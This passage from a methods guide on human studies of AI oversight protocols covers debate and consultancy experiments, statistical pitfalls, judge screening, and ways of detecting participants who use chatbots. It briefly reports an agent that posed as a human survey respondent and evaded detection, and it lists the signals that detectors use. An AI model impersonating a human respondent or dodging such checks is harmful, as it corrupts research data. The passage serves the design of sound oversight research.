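Both problems occurred in the first study by Recchia and colleagues. Their full models included numeracy, a reasoning test, the question topic, and terms for judge and question. The two models that predicted right or wrong answers failed to converge, and two others had singular fits. The researchers reported the full models where they could, alongside simplified models that dropped the extra measures and the terms for judge and question. Without the judge and question terms, the simplified models treat every answer as independent. With four questions per person and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect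 is only 1.15, so this probably did little harm. With 48 questions per person it would be 3.35, and the same simplification could make a chance difference look statistically significant.

A better response is to simplify the model in steps. The researcher can first try a different fitting algorithm, then remove extra measures such as test scores, then remove terms whose estimated variation is zero. If the design repeats judges and questions, their terms should be removed last. If the model still fails, a reliable fallback is to compute one score per judge and compare the scores with a t-test. Another is to resample or shuffle whole clusters. Carro and colleagues used a cluster method for judges who discussed a debate in small groups. They counted the net change in correct answers in each chat room, then randomly flipped the signs of those changes many times to see how often chance would produce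 a total as large as the real one. It's best to write down the order of these steps before collecting data, as Recchia's team did for their second study.

### Testing one condition against the other

Testing each condition separately and comparing which results are significant is a common mistake, because a significant result and a non-significant one can be too close to tell apart. For example, Carro and colleagues report that accuracy rose significantly after debate but not after consultancy. That alone doesn't show that debate raised accuracy more than consultancy did.

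Each of their two tests compares a group with its own earlier answers, not with another group. For human judges, the researchers report a direct test between their two kinds of debate, but none between debate and consultancy.

Readers can run that test from the published percentages, and the answer depends on what they compare:

- **Final accuracy.** Debate's 8.9-point lead has a p-value of about 0.25. The 95% confidence interval runs from about six points behind to 24 points ahead.
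- **Change from the starting answer.** Debate's 18.8-point lead has a p-value of about 0.03 before any correction for multiple tests, but the debate group's lower start inflates it.
- **Final accuracy, adjusted for the starting answer.** If both groups had started with the same mix of right and wrong answers, debate would be about 12 points ahead, with a p-value of about 0.08.

The adjusted comparison is the fairest of these, and its result is suggestive but not conclusive. In this experiment, debate's advantage came from judges who started out right. Of these, 90% kept the right answer after debate, but only 56% did after consultancy. Among judges who started out wrong, consultancy corrected 41% and debate 35%. Confirming a gap of 8.9 points in final accuracy would take about 500 judges per condition.

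The same mistake can happen when researchers split one study into parts. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, people with the list of research questions did significantly worse on all three outcomes in the first wave but not in the second. The researchers suggest that the second wave's new bonuses and instructions may have masked the harm, though they add that this wave was smaller. Comparing the two waves directly, using the published means and standard deviations, gives a p-value of about 0.15 for the change in log-odds, so the waves may not differ.

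Testing whether an effect is larger in one group than another takes far more data. Detecting a ten-point difference between two effects takes about four times as many judgements as detecting a single ten-point effect. In the running example, that means more than 1,000 judgements per condition.

### Several tests at once

Splitting the data can also hide an effect that is clear overall. Liu and colleagues measured an 8.6-point shift for four kinds of manipulative rhetoric taken together (95% CI 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002), but none of the four was significant separately.

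| Manipulation | Shift in verdicts | 95% confidence interval | p-value | p-value after Holm correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 | 0.209 |
| Early anchor | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 | 0.315 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 | 0.401 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 | 0.401 |

The plan gave each kind of rhetoric 80 judgements, a quarter of the manipulated total, which makes each confidence interval about twice as wide as the overall one. All four estimates are close to the overall figure, and a test found no significant differences among them (p = 0.956). The study supports the claim that rhetoric of this sort sways judges, but it doesn't show which kind works best or that any of the four is harmless. Establishing an 8.6-point effect for each kind separately would have taken between three and four times as many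 judgements of each.

The last column corrects for the number of tests. A researcher who runs four independent tests at the 5% level has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm when no real effect exists. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method controls the same risk but is less severe. With four tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three, the next by two and the largest by one. If a corrected value would be lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. Here 0.052 × 4 gives about 0.21, 0.105 × 3 gives about 0.32 and 0.201 × 2 gives about 0.40. The last p-value is also 0.201, so its corrected value is raised to 0.40.

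Correcting for multiple tests can change what a study appears to have found. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues tested eight hypotheses, including one that people would move less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong. They counted that hypothesis as supported, with a p-value of 0.02. Applying Holm's method to all eight raises the p-value to 0.08. For their second study, they tested only three hypotheses, partly to reduce the risk of false positives.

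Correcting for more tests requires more data to keep the same power. With four equally important comparisons and the Bonferroni correction, the significance threshold for each falls from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the number of judgements needed per condition rises from 260 to about 370. A researcher with a limited budget can avoid this by naming one main comparison in advance and presenting the others as exploratory.

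## Recruiting and screening participants

Judges in an oversight study have to be careful but lack the knowledge that the study tests. If they skim, the results mostly measure inattention, and if they already know the answers, the study doesn't test oversight. These requirements conflict because people who read closely and reason well also tend to know more, so a researcher who hires only the best workers may end up with judges who don't need the AI.

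The risk that judges already know the answers depends on the questions. Michael et al. and Khan et al. asked about stories that they hid from their judges, so they could safely recruit the most capable people available. When questions come from exams or concern public facts, the most capable judges are also the most likely to know the answers, and researchers may have to test people for that knowledge.

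Researchers have found judges in four main places, each with a different cost in validity.

| Source | What it gives | What it costs in validity |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Hundreds of people, few of them specialists | Uneven effort, and little evidence of skill beforehand |
| Vetted pools | Careful work over several weeks | A small group, more able and more practised than most people |
| Students and staff | Close contact and unusual skills | People who resemble each other and may know what the researchers hope to find |
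| Domain experts | A check on the answers, and realistic overseers for professional work | People who can often answer without the AI, and who are hard to keep |

### Crowdworkers

Both Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in paid research, as did Recchia and colleagues for their first study. Researchers can filter participants by approval rate, the share of a person's past submissions that other researchers accepted. Carro's team required at least 95% and Recchia's team at least 97%. A 100% filter would exclude anyone with a single rejection, even an undeserved one.

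A high approval rate means that someone completed earlier tasks satisfactorily. Those tasks may have been five-minute surveys, which are weak evidence that the person will spend half an hour weighing a technical argument. Neither team varied its approval-rate cutoff, so their results can't show whether 97% gets better judges than 95%. Carro's team still had to discard some people for inattention or haste, so the filter wasn't enough by itself.

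Confirming that crowdworkers lack the relevant knowledge is easier, because researchers can ask them the question before offering any help. Carro's judges were right 48.5% of the time on two-option questions about obscure science, no better than chance. Recchia's judges did slightly better than chance overall, and were right 60% of the time when they said they weren't just guessing, so a few of them probably knew something. Rahman's judges started at about 62% accuracy on questions about a pandemic that all of them had lived through.

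### Vetted pools

Recchia's team came to doubt that crowdworkers were committed enough. Judges in the first study had spent a median of seven minutes on each question. For the second study, the researchers recruited English speakers in the United Kingdom through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Candidates first completed a miniature version of the task, and a project manager or the lead researcher admitted those who had been prompt, committed and cooperative. This trial selected for conduct rather than correct answers, so it gave no direct advantage to people who knew law or medicine.

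Some participants drop out of long studies even after screening. Three of the 70 freelancers planned for the first wave didn't finish, so the researchers enlarged the second. They also allowed substitutions, and at least one freelancer handed the work to someone else. The trial task gives no information about a substitute who never took it. Researchers running a study over several weeks should either forbid substitutions or record them and give each substitute the same trial task.

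Khan and colleagues screened participants for judgement as well as conduct. They recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a company that finds workers by referral and vets them for general reasoning. After a week of training, each worker spent a second week judging 24 questions of the same difficulty as those in the main study. The researchers then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality, which left 21 people. Since a quarter of 30 is seven or eight, only one or two people can have been removed for their explanations alone.

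The researchers ranked the workers by agreement rather than accuracy, even though they had the answer key. Oversight is meant for questions whose answers nobody has, so a real overseer couldn't use an answer key to pick a panel. When the researchers later ranked the workers by accuracy as a check, the order was similar.

Screening by agreement worked here because the majority was usually right. If a persuasive AI fooled most of the judges, the same rule would remove the few who were not fooled. Agreement is also a noisy measure. For a worker who agrees with the consensus 80% of the time, the standard error over 24 questions is about eight percentage points, so some workers near the cut-off were probably unlucky rather than worse at the task. Researchers with an answer key for practice questions can at least check whether agreement and accuracy correlate before relying on agreement.

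All 21 judges worked under every protocol, so the selection doesn't obviously favour debate over consultancy. It does affect the absolute figures, such as the 88% accuracy with debate, because these judges had passed two rounds of vetting. The original 30 would probably have scored a little lower.

Researchers can also have a company select participants. Bowman and colleagues had Surge AI, a data-labelling firm, choose, train and pay their ten workers. Researchers who do this should ask the company for its selection criteria and publish them, since they are part of the method.

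### Students, staff and friends

All 19 people in the study by Michael and colleagues worked for New York University at the time. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of training in Jewish legal argument. The researchers recruited from the debate team because they wanted the strongest debaters they could get. Having everyone at one university also made scheduling easier. Participants could log in whenever they liked, but the researchers set aside hours each week so that debaters and judges could answer each other quickly.

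The same people also served as judges, which makes the results harder to apply to ordinary overseers, who haven't spent months defending false answers and learning how a dishonest debater hides evidence. A bigger worry is that some judges belonged to the research team. These judges made up almost a third of the participants and presumably knew that the study was testing whether debate beats consultancy. A judge who hopes that debate will work might unintentionally read a debate a little more patiently than a consultancy. Participants couldn't see who else was in a debate until it was over, which guards against favouring friends but doesn't address this bias. If researchers must judge in their own study, they should report the outsiders' results separately.

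Friends and acquaintances are cheaper still, but they often don't finish. Tabach (2026) recruited participants for *Can Humans Detect AI?* through Instagram, LinkedIn and WhatsApp. Judges saw pairs of opinion pieces and picked the one they thought a human had written, although both writers had used a chatbot. People completed 76 of the 315 judging sessions they started, or about a quarter. Tabach also counted the answers from unfinished sessions, for a total of 1,999 answers. That is reasonable if people left because they were busy, but if they left because they found the task hard, the answers come disproportionately from people who found it easy.

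### Removing people who know too much

Bowman and colleagues had five participants on each task and excluded one from each set of results for doing too well without the model. The person excluded from the exam questions scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%, and the person excluded from the timed story questions scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but based on their other interactions with the two, they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

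Putting these people back raises the unassisted averages to

(84 + 4 × 57.2) ÷ 5 ≈ 63% on the exam questions

(89 + 4 × 48.6) ÷ 5 ≈ 57% on the stories

How much the removal changes the gain from AI help depends on how well the two removed participants did with the model, and the published averages leave out those scores too. If the model neither helped nor hurt them, the gain falls from 18 points to about 15 on the exam questions, and from 28 to about 23 on the stories. If the model pulled them down to the others' level, the gains are about 13 and 20 points. Under either assumption, the model still helped the group on average, so the removal didn't create the gain.

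Removing the two participants narrowed the study's claim to people who do worse than the chatbot on their own. With everyone included, the study would be about what happens when a company hires ten capable people and gives them a chatbot. A manager who hires ten reviewers will probably get some who do better than the chatbot, and using it may not help them or may make them worse.

Removing people after seeing their scores is also risky because high scores are partly luck. Suppose 20 judges would each be right 60% of the time with or without AI help. If each answers ten questions alone, about one in six will score 80% or more by chance. If the researchers drop those people for being too skilled, the rest will average about 55% unassisted but still about 60% with the AI, so the study will report a gain of nearly five points even though the AI didn't help. Bowman's study had much less of this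 problem because each person answered 100 questions, and a gap of 27 points is far too large to be luck. In a study with a few questions per judge, the false gain could be as large as a real one.

A screening test before the study would avoid most of the selection effect, which Bowman's team calls unavoidable. Researchers would set aside some questions from the same source, give them to every candidate without AI help, and turn away anyone who scores above a preset limit. Everyone else would do the study on new questions, and nobody would be excluded from the analysis for scoring well. Luck on the screening test would matter little, because the unassisted baseline would come from the new questions.

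Twenty screening questions would have been enough to screen out people who already did well on Bowman's exam task. If the researchers had turned away anyone who got 14 or more right, a person whose true accuracy was 84% would have had a 3% chance of getting through. An ordinary worker with 57% accuracy would have had a 17% chance of being turned away. Those mistakes would have required some extra recruiting but wouldn't have biased the result.

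The screening test has to require the same skill as the study. Researchers wouldn't have found the speed-reader with a trivia quiz, so that task needed a timed reading test. Candidates also shouldn't learn that a low score gets them the job, or some will fail on purpose. Researchers can pay everyone for the test and keep the cutoff score to themselves.

A screening test can check for care as well as specialist knowledge, as long as researchers score the two separately. To check for care, the test can include a few questions about a short on-screen passage that any attentive reader can answer. The specialist questions identify people who know too much. A good judge answers the passage questions correctly and does poorly on the specialist ones. With a single combined score, researchers would either reject careful people or accept careless ones.

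Asking people about their background is cheaper than testing them, though probably less reliable. Recchia and colleagues asked their freelancers about their experience with medicine, law and invented languages, the subjects covered in the study. None of this experience detectably predicted how much confidence people placed in the right answers. The researchers kept participants who had such experience and included it in the statistical model, which is safer than dropping them when nobody knows whether the experience matters.

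### Choosing people for what they believe

Some studies need judges with a particular belief, because they test whether an oversight protocol can help people who may have already made up their minds. In their study of COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues counted people as sceptics if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Finding these participants took several stages.

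| Stage | People | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible on Prolific | 39,736 | In the United States, proficient in English, with a stated view for or against COVID-19 vaccines |
| Survey | 650 | Valid answers about their background, politics and views on the virus, vaccines and masks |
| Shortlist | 158 | Clear and consistent answers, and a balance of backgrounds |
| Consultancy judges | 68 | Thorough answers at a plausible speed, 34 from each side |
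| Debate judges | 51 | Thoughtful engagement and well-argued reasons in the consultancy phase |

The last stage weakens the study's main comparison. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and then the researchers invited only the 51 most thoughtful to judge debates. The debate judges were therefore better on average, and they had already practised on the same kind of claim. Either advantage could account for part of debate's ten-point lead in final accuracy.

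The 51 judges selected for the debates don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19 than the full group. Before any help, they were right 63.2% of the time in the debates, and the full group was right 61.4% of the time in the consultancies. But the researchers selected judges for how well they engaged with an AI's arguments, which initial answers don't measure. Comparing these judges' debates with their own earlier consultancies would remove the effect of selection, but not the effect of practice. Having the same people do both phases in a randomly assigned order would have avoided both problems.

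The screening also separated people by general outlook better than by their beliefs about the claims they later judged. Before the debates, the mainstream group was right 64.2% of the time and the sceptical group 62.0%. For example, one claim was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to COVID-19, and a person can distrust vaccines and masks without having any view on that.

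Carro and colleagues got a much sharper split by asking about the topic of the debate. They wrote each false claim to fit the false general belief about its topic. In the main debate experiment, people with the true general belief were initially right about the specific claim 62% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the false belief. But across all five experiments, the general belief matched the specific one only about two-thirds of the time. Researchers who need judges who start out wrong should therefore ask about the exact claim. Screening on general attitudes shows what sort of person a participant is, which may be what matters in a study of, say, political identity.

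Multi-stage screening also affects which people with a given belief end up in a study. About one in ten people who completed Rahman's survey became judges, and to qualify they had to give clear, consistent and thorough answers. Sceptics who write careful explanations for a university study may be more open to evidence than sceptics in general, so the study could overstate how well debate changes the minds of people who never sign up for research.

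### Domain experts

Experts can write and check the questions, set a benchmark for the other judges, or do the judging themselves. Recchia and colleagues used experts to prepare the questions. An expert wrote the questions on Lojban, the invented language, from scratch. For law and medicine, the team adapted professional materials so that nobody could find an answer by pasting the question into a search engine. Experts helped with this and verified the answers.

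The experts also reviewed the AI-written lists of research questions that half the freelancers received. Where the AI's answer was wrong, they said at least one of the suggestions seemed likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer, though often fewer than half did. The lists didn't make the freelancers more accurate, so the experts' judgment was a poor guide to what would help. Researchers can use experts to remove useless material, but they need to test the rest on non-experts.

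Researchers often take the expert score they compare against from earlier work instead of measuring it. Bowman's team compared their judges with a score of 90% on the exam questions, which the questions' creators had estimated for a committee of experts. Khan's team used 89%, the score of earlier readers who had the full text and answered a wider set of story questions. They treated it as a lower bound because their own set included only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly.

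It would be better to have a few experts answer the study's questions with the same screen and time limit as everyone else. Their score would show how much room the non-experts have to improve. If several experts give the same "wrong" answer to a question, the official answer may be faulty. Some experts could also use the oversight protocol, to test whether it helps or distracts people who already know the subject.

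Experts who judge AI work tend to redo it themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which domain experts were supposed to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most of them began by grading every test by hand and comparing their marks with the AI's. Some later proposed looking for the cases where the AI was most likely to be wrong, such as tests with no points, full points or unusual answers. A judge who redoes the task may be very accurate, but the study then measures the expert's own knowledge, and judging takes as long as doing the task without AI. If a study uses experts as judges, the instructions should say whether they may solve the problem themselves, and a time limit can make doing so impractical.

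Expert verdicts are not always a sound answer key either, and they are safest on questions with a settled answer. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared research ideas from an AI with ideas from human researchers. Expert reviewers first rated the AI's proposals as more likely to work, at 6.0 out of 10 against 4.8 for the human proposals. Other experts then spent about 100 hours each carrying out an idea. When reviewers saw the finished projects, the AI's ideas fell to 4.1 for effectiveness while the human ideas stayed at 4.8, although the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. The experts who judged the proposals could easily have overrated the AI, and a sandwiching study that used their ratings as the correct answers would then have marked its best judges wrong.

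To find experts, the researchers in the same study advertised on social media, contacted qualified people directly and recruited at conferences. They screened candidates by checking their research profiles and interviewing them. Those who finished had an average of about 15 papers each. Participants chose their topics, and the researchers randomly assigned them an idea from those topics, so people worked within their expertise but couldn't pick the most promising ideas. Participants could also keep the projects and develop them into their own papers, which gave them a reason to finish besides the pay.

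Even so, only 43 of the 66 people who started (65%) finished within three months. One dropped out because the assigned idea was too vague to carry out, and the others left for personal reasons. At that rate, a researcher who needs 20 experts to finish should start with about 31. Judging takes much less commitment. The study's 58 reviewers each judged two to five projects and wrote 181 reviews in total, averaging 52 minutes per review. An expert can fit that into an ordinary week. AI debaters also make scheduling easier than human ones, since an expert can judge their debates at any time.

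Dropout is most dangerous after random assignment. The 43 finishers included 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. If people with bad ideas had been more likely to give up, the remaining projects would have made the ideas in their group look better than they were. Reporting how many people started and finished in each condition, and why people left, lets readers judge how serious this problem is. Small groups can also end up unequal by chance. In this study, the people carrying out AI ideas rated their familiarity with the topic at 3.4 out of 5, against 2.9 for those with human ideas. As with starting beliefs, the remedy is to randomly assign conditions within each level of experience.

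### Who the filters leave out

Filters for language and country shape all of these samples. Carro and colleagues accepted only people whose first language was English. Khan and colleagues required fluent English, Rahman and colleagues required proficiency and residence in the United States, and the freelancers in the second study by Recchia and colleagues all lived in the United Kingdom. Language filters make sense because judges have to follow long written arguments, and mistakes caused by misreading are not evidence about the protocol. The country filter made sense for Rahman and colleagues because their questions about vaccines and masks had a particular political meaning in the United States.

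But the results then apply to a narrow group. People all over the world use and rate AI systems, many of them in a second language. A second-language reader may find it harder to spot an evasive answer, or may be less impressed by polished prose, and these samples can't test either possibility. Recchia's team asked their freelancers whether they had native-level English and found that it made no detectable difference, but all of them already spoke English well enough to work in it. Rahman's team note that their judges don't represent the American population either.

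A first-language filter is also a crude way to check reading ability. It excludes a Dutch lawyer who works in English every day but admits a native speaker who reads poorly. A short reading test on the kind of argument judges will see would measure the skill directly, and researchers could use the same passage to check whether participants read carefully.

Some filters exclude people for practical reasons that have little to do with judging. Recchia's first study required a desktop or laptop, which made sense for a chat interface with several panels but excluded anyone who has only a phone. The experts in the study by Si and colleagues came from seven countries, including India and Nepal, but had to write up their work in English. Researchers who want to claim that a protocol works for people in general could repeat the study in another language, translating the questions and having the AI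 write the debates directly in that language.

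## Checking that answers come from attentive humans

Participants who pass a study's filters and screening tests may still skim, click at random or ask a chatbot. Chatbot use is especially harmful in an oversight study, because the study measures what AI help adds to human judgement. If judges in the unassisted group use a chatbot, the baseline rises and the protocol seems to help less than it does.

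Trial designers call this contamination. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also describes an opposite problem, in which people who know they don't have AI get discouraged and try less, which makes the AI look more useful than it is.

Suppose that judges are right 57% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the protocol. If a fifth of the unassisted judges secretly copy a model that is right 90% of the time, the group's score becomes

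0.8 × 57% + 0.2 × 90% = 63.6%

The true gain is 18 points, but the study measures 11.4. Smaller gains take more judgements to detect, so the cost rises too.

| Unassisted judges who copy the model | Measured baseline | Measured gain | Judgements needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 18.0 points | 105 |
| 5% | 58.7% | 16.3 points | 125 |
| 10% | 60.3% | 14.7 points | 155 |
| 20% | 63.6% | 11.4 points | 255 |

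If a fifth of the unassisted judges cheated, a study planned with 105 judgements per condition would have only about a 44% chance of detecting the gain. If a fifth of the judges in each condition copied the model, the measured gain would be 14.4 points.

Participants who secretly copy a chatbot's answers distort the results more when the chatbot is more accurate. In the 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, workers alone did as well on exam questions as the model with a simple prompt, so copying it would have changed little. Chatbots now do far better on exams. Studies in which the judges can't see the story they are asked about are safer, though a chatbot may recognize a published story from its training data or find it online.

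### How often participants use chatbots

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older crowdwork marketplace, had used a language model to summarize a text. Summaries are easy to hand to a chatbot, so Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran an ordinary five-minute opinion survey in summer 2025. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 people on MTurk.

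On MTurk, one person may also be running several accounts. About 41% of Xu and Malkin's MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, and *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) estimates that between 33% and 56.4% of accounts in two other MTurk studies were probably "puppets" of this kind. In an oversight study, judgements that look independent would then come from the same person. These problems make MTurk a poor place to measure an unassisted baseline.

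The most direct evidence of AI use on Prolific comes from workers' chat histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched 712,930 Prolific submissions from 408 workers with the workers' ChatGPT histories. All of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, and about 68% had used it on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions. Most of the workers also used other chatbots, which the researchers couldn't see.

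Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. An approval-rate filter won't remove them, because study owners approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same as for unassisted ones. Study owners also approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI.

AI use in an oversight study will probably exceed the 1% average across Prolific, which includes quick opinion surveys. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more likely in longer and better-paid tasks. Judging tasks tend to be long and fairly well paid, and their questions have right answers that a chatbot can supply. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports three Prolific studies from 2025 with 928 participants, in which keystroke records showed that about 9% had submitted text they couldn't have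 typed. These people outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

The closest parallel to an oversight study is an experiment in Argentina by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*. They asked 1,174 adults to solve a business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without, and told everyone not to consult outside sources. About 13% of the group without the assistant probably used AI anyway. Researchers planning an online baseline could reasonably assume that one in ten judges will do the same without safeguards.

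### Automated respondents

An AI agent can also complete an entire study. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that answered surveys like a plausible human respondent. It evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*.

Researchers disagree about how many such agents are already taking part. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Between 11% and 16% of those on MTurk were automated, compared with 1% or less everywhere else. Most of the automated respondents behaved like old-fashioned scripts rather than language models. Differences in quality between human respondents were a much larger problem. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding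 across online survey platforms* gives higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, as did 2.4% of people tested in person.

The lower estimate comes from a Prolific-funded study that used Prolific's own detector. The detector had caught all 125 test surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans, but Westwood objected that outsiders can't check it, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports. Neither study establishes the rate in a given sample, so researchers should run their own checks. A Prolific experiment from early 2026, *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026), removed one of 1,396 participants for automated responding.

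Agents are also getting cheaper. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agents through the same survey 40 times each. Three ran on the researchers' own computer and cost nothing but electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught all nine. Logging paste attempts, for instance, caught two agents every time but never caught the other seven. Written answers separated agents from humans better than timing or ratings did.

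Prolific's check for chatbot text doesn't cover fixed-format answers, which is awkward for oversight studies because a judgement is usually a click and a probability. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of assisted submissions involved this kind of answer. Researchers can ask judges to explain each verdict in a sentence or two, so that there is some text to examine.

Platforms have responded mostly by verifying identity. CloudResearch, another recruitment company, says on its website that members of its Connect panel must provide a government ID and a matching selfie. Prolific also verifies IDs. Under the terms in its *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, Prolific refunds double the cost of any submission that its bot check flags, for studies published since the end of March 2026. The offer covers only studies built with one of four survey tools, so a team that writes its own debate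 interface probably can't use it. An ID check at sign-up also can't stop a real person from handing the task to an AI agent later.

### Defences and what they catch

The easiest defence is to ask people not to use AI, which also means they can't claim they weren't told. When Xu and Malkin asked this of participants on Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group the drop could be due to chance. Veselovsky and colleagues found that up to 24% of workers used AI after being asked not to, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025).

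Comprehension questions check whether a judge has understood the instructions or the material. Chatbots answer them easily, yet in Xu and Malkin's study, only 67.4% of suspected AI users got a simple one right, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin guess that the suspected users relied on AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, so the gap may have more to do with the platform than with AI.

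Open questions make it easier to spot participants who use AI. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, 41% of suspected AI users answered in more than one word, compared with 6% of the others. When they asked whom people would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Models' typical answers change over time, so researchers should test their questions on several current chatbots before launch.

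**Reading speed.** Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who read the debate at more than 400 words a minute, which means finishing a 2,000-word debate in under five minutes. They also excluded people who failed a question about the story. Together, the rules removed 31 of 400 people, or nearly 8%.

Minimum completion times catch skimmers, but they may do little to catch chatbot users. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, against six for the others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 155 researchers, found that unusually fast completion was one of the two most common signs they used to detect AI.

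**Minimum time per question.** In their first study, Recchia and colleagues replaced participants who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three of the comprehension questions in the instructions wrong. An average is a lenient rule, because someone who spent seven minutes on the first question and 20 seconds on each of the other three would average exactly two minutes and stay in. A minimum for each question would exclude them. Some studies, including Liu's, also keep each speech on screen for a minimum time, but a judge can spend that time looking at something else.

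**Blocked pasting.** When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, suspected AI use fell from 83.7% to at least 27.5%, but the data didn't get much better. About 29% of participants gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions, and about 14% sent no keystroke data, probably because they had switched off the script that recorded it. Blocking also doesn't stop someone from photographing the screen, and it removes the paste record that would have exposed them. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting and watching for it.

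**Process records** are logs of what participants do on the page, such as typing, pasting and switching to another tab. A single event is weak evidence. About 31% of Xu and Malkin's participants copied or pasted at least once, so their rule flagged people who did both or who pasted repeatedly. Frequent tab switching was a poor signal because it produced many false alarms and missed many suspects.

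Cruces and colleagues logged whether people left the page and saved each person's draft every minute. In the group without AI, 31% left the page during the task, but the researchers suspected AI use only when the person's draft also contained chatbot traces or suddenly grew by as much as the drafts of people using the assistant. A judge who only clicks A or B leaves no draft, so the best available record is probably a switch to another tab just before the answer changes. This is weaker evidence, which is another reason to ask for written explanations. Researchers should tell participants in the consent form what they record.

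**Supervision.** Watching people work, in a room or over a video call, is the most direct defence but the least tested. Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot with 88 student volunteers and saw none of them browsing other websites, which was common among online participants. This suggests that supervision works, though student volunteers may behave better than paid strangers even without supervision.

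It's better to supervise everyone, or the same randomly chosen share of each condition, than only the unassisted group. Being watched might change how hard people try, and the groups would then differ in more than the AI help. Accuracy in a small supervised group can't reveal contamination, because detecting a rise from 57% to 63.6% would take about 860 judgements with supervision and as many without.

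Researchers can ask participants at the end whether they used AI and promise that the answer won't affect their pay. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants said no, although the paste records had flagged five of them. On MTurk, 38.8% admitted using AI. Self-reports therefore give at best a lower bound on AI use. The question is still worth including because it takes seconds and because the commercial browser agents that the same researchers tested in February 2026 usually admitted to being AI.

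Reading judges' explanations can reveal problems that automatic checks miss. When Recchia and colleagues read the notes of judges who had answered correctly despite a wrong guess from the AI, they found one who had broken the rules by consulting an outside source. In four other cases, people had apparently chosen the opposite of the answer they meant.

No combination of these checks is complete. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) similarly found that removing bogus respondents generally improved the data but that no single method reliably solved the problem.

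### When exclusions bias the result

When a check flags participants, researchers have to decide whether to drop them, and dropping the wrong people can produce a false effect. This usually happens when a rule removes more people from one condition than from the other.

Suppose 57 of 100 unassisted judges are right, and 20 of those 57 know the answer at once and click within a minute. The other 80 judges take more than two minutes, and 37 of them are right. A researcher who excludes everyone faster than two minutes will drop the 20 fast judges, and the baseline will fall from 57% to 46% (37 of 80). Judges in the debate condition have to read the debate first, so nearly all of them take more than two minutes and stay in. The measured gain from debate grows from 18 points to about 29, although nobody judged any better.

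A limit in words per minute, like the one Liu's team used, avoids this because it adjusts for the amount of text. It can still exclude people unevenly. Some of the team's debates contained deliberate padding, and if padding makes people skim, the limit removes some of the readers on whom the padding worked. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the group that read the AI's arguments for both answers had more to read, so they could more easily meet the two-minute minimum average. This probably mattered little, since the median was about seven minutes. Recchia and colleagues replaced the people they excluded, which restores the sample size but not the balance, because the replacements have to pass the same uneven rule.

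Exclusion rules that depend on judges' verdicts are worse. Unassisted judges who score suspiciously well may have used a chatbot, but dropping them for their scores inflates the protocol's apparent benefit, just as dropping people for knowing too much does. Exclusions should rest on evidence other than accuracy, such as a pasted chatbot reply.

Even good evidence of cheating may not justify excluding participants if researchers can collect it in only one condition. Cruces and colleagues suspected some people in the group without the AI assistant of cheating but kept them in the main analysis. Some people in the group with the assistant would also have cheated if assigned to work without it, but researchers can't identify them. Removing cheaters from only one group would have undone the random assignment. Keeping them made the measured benefit of AI smaller than the true one, which is the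 safer error when researchers hope to find a benefit.

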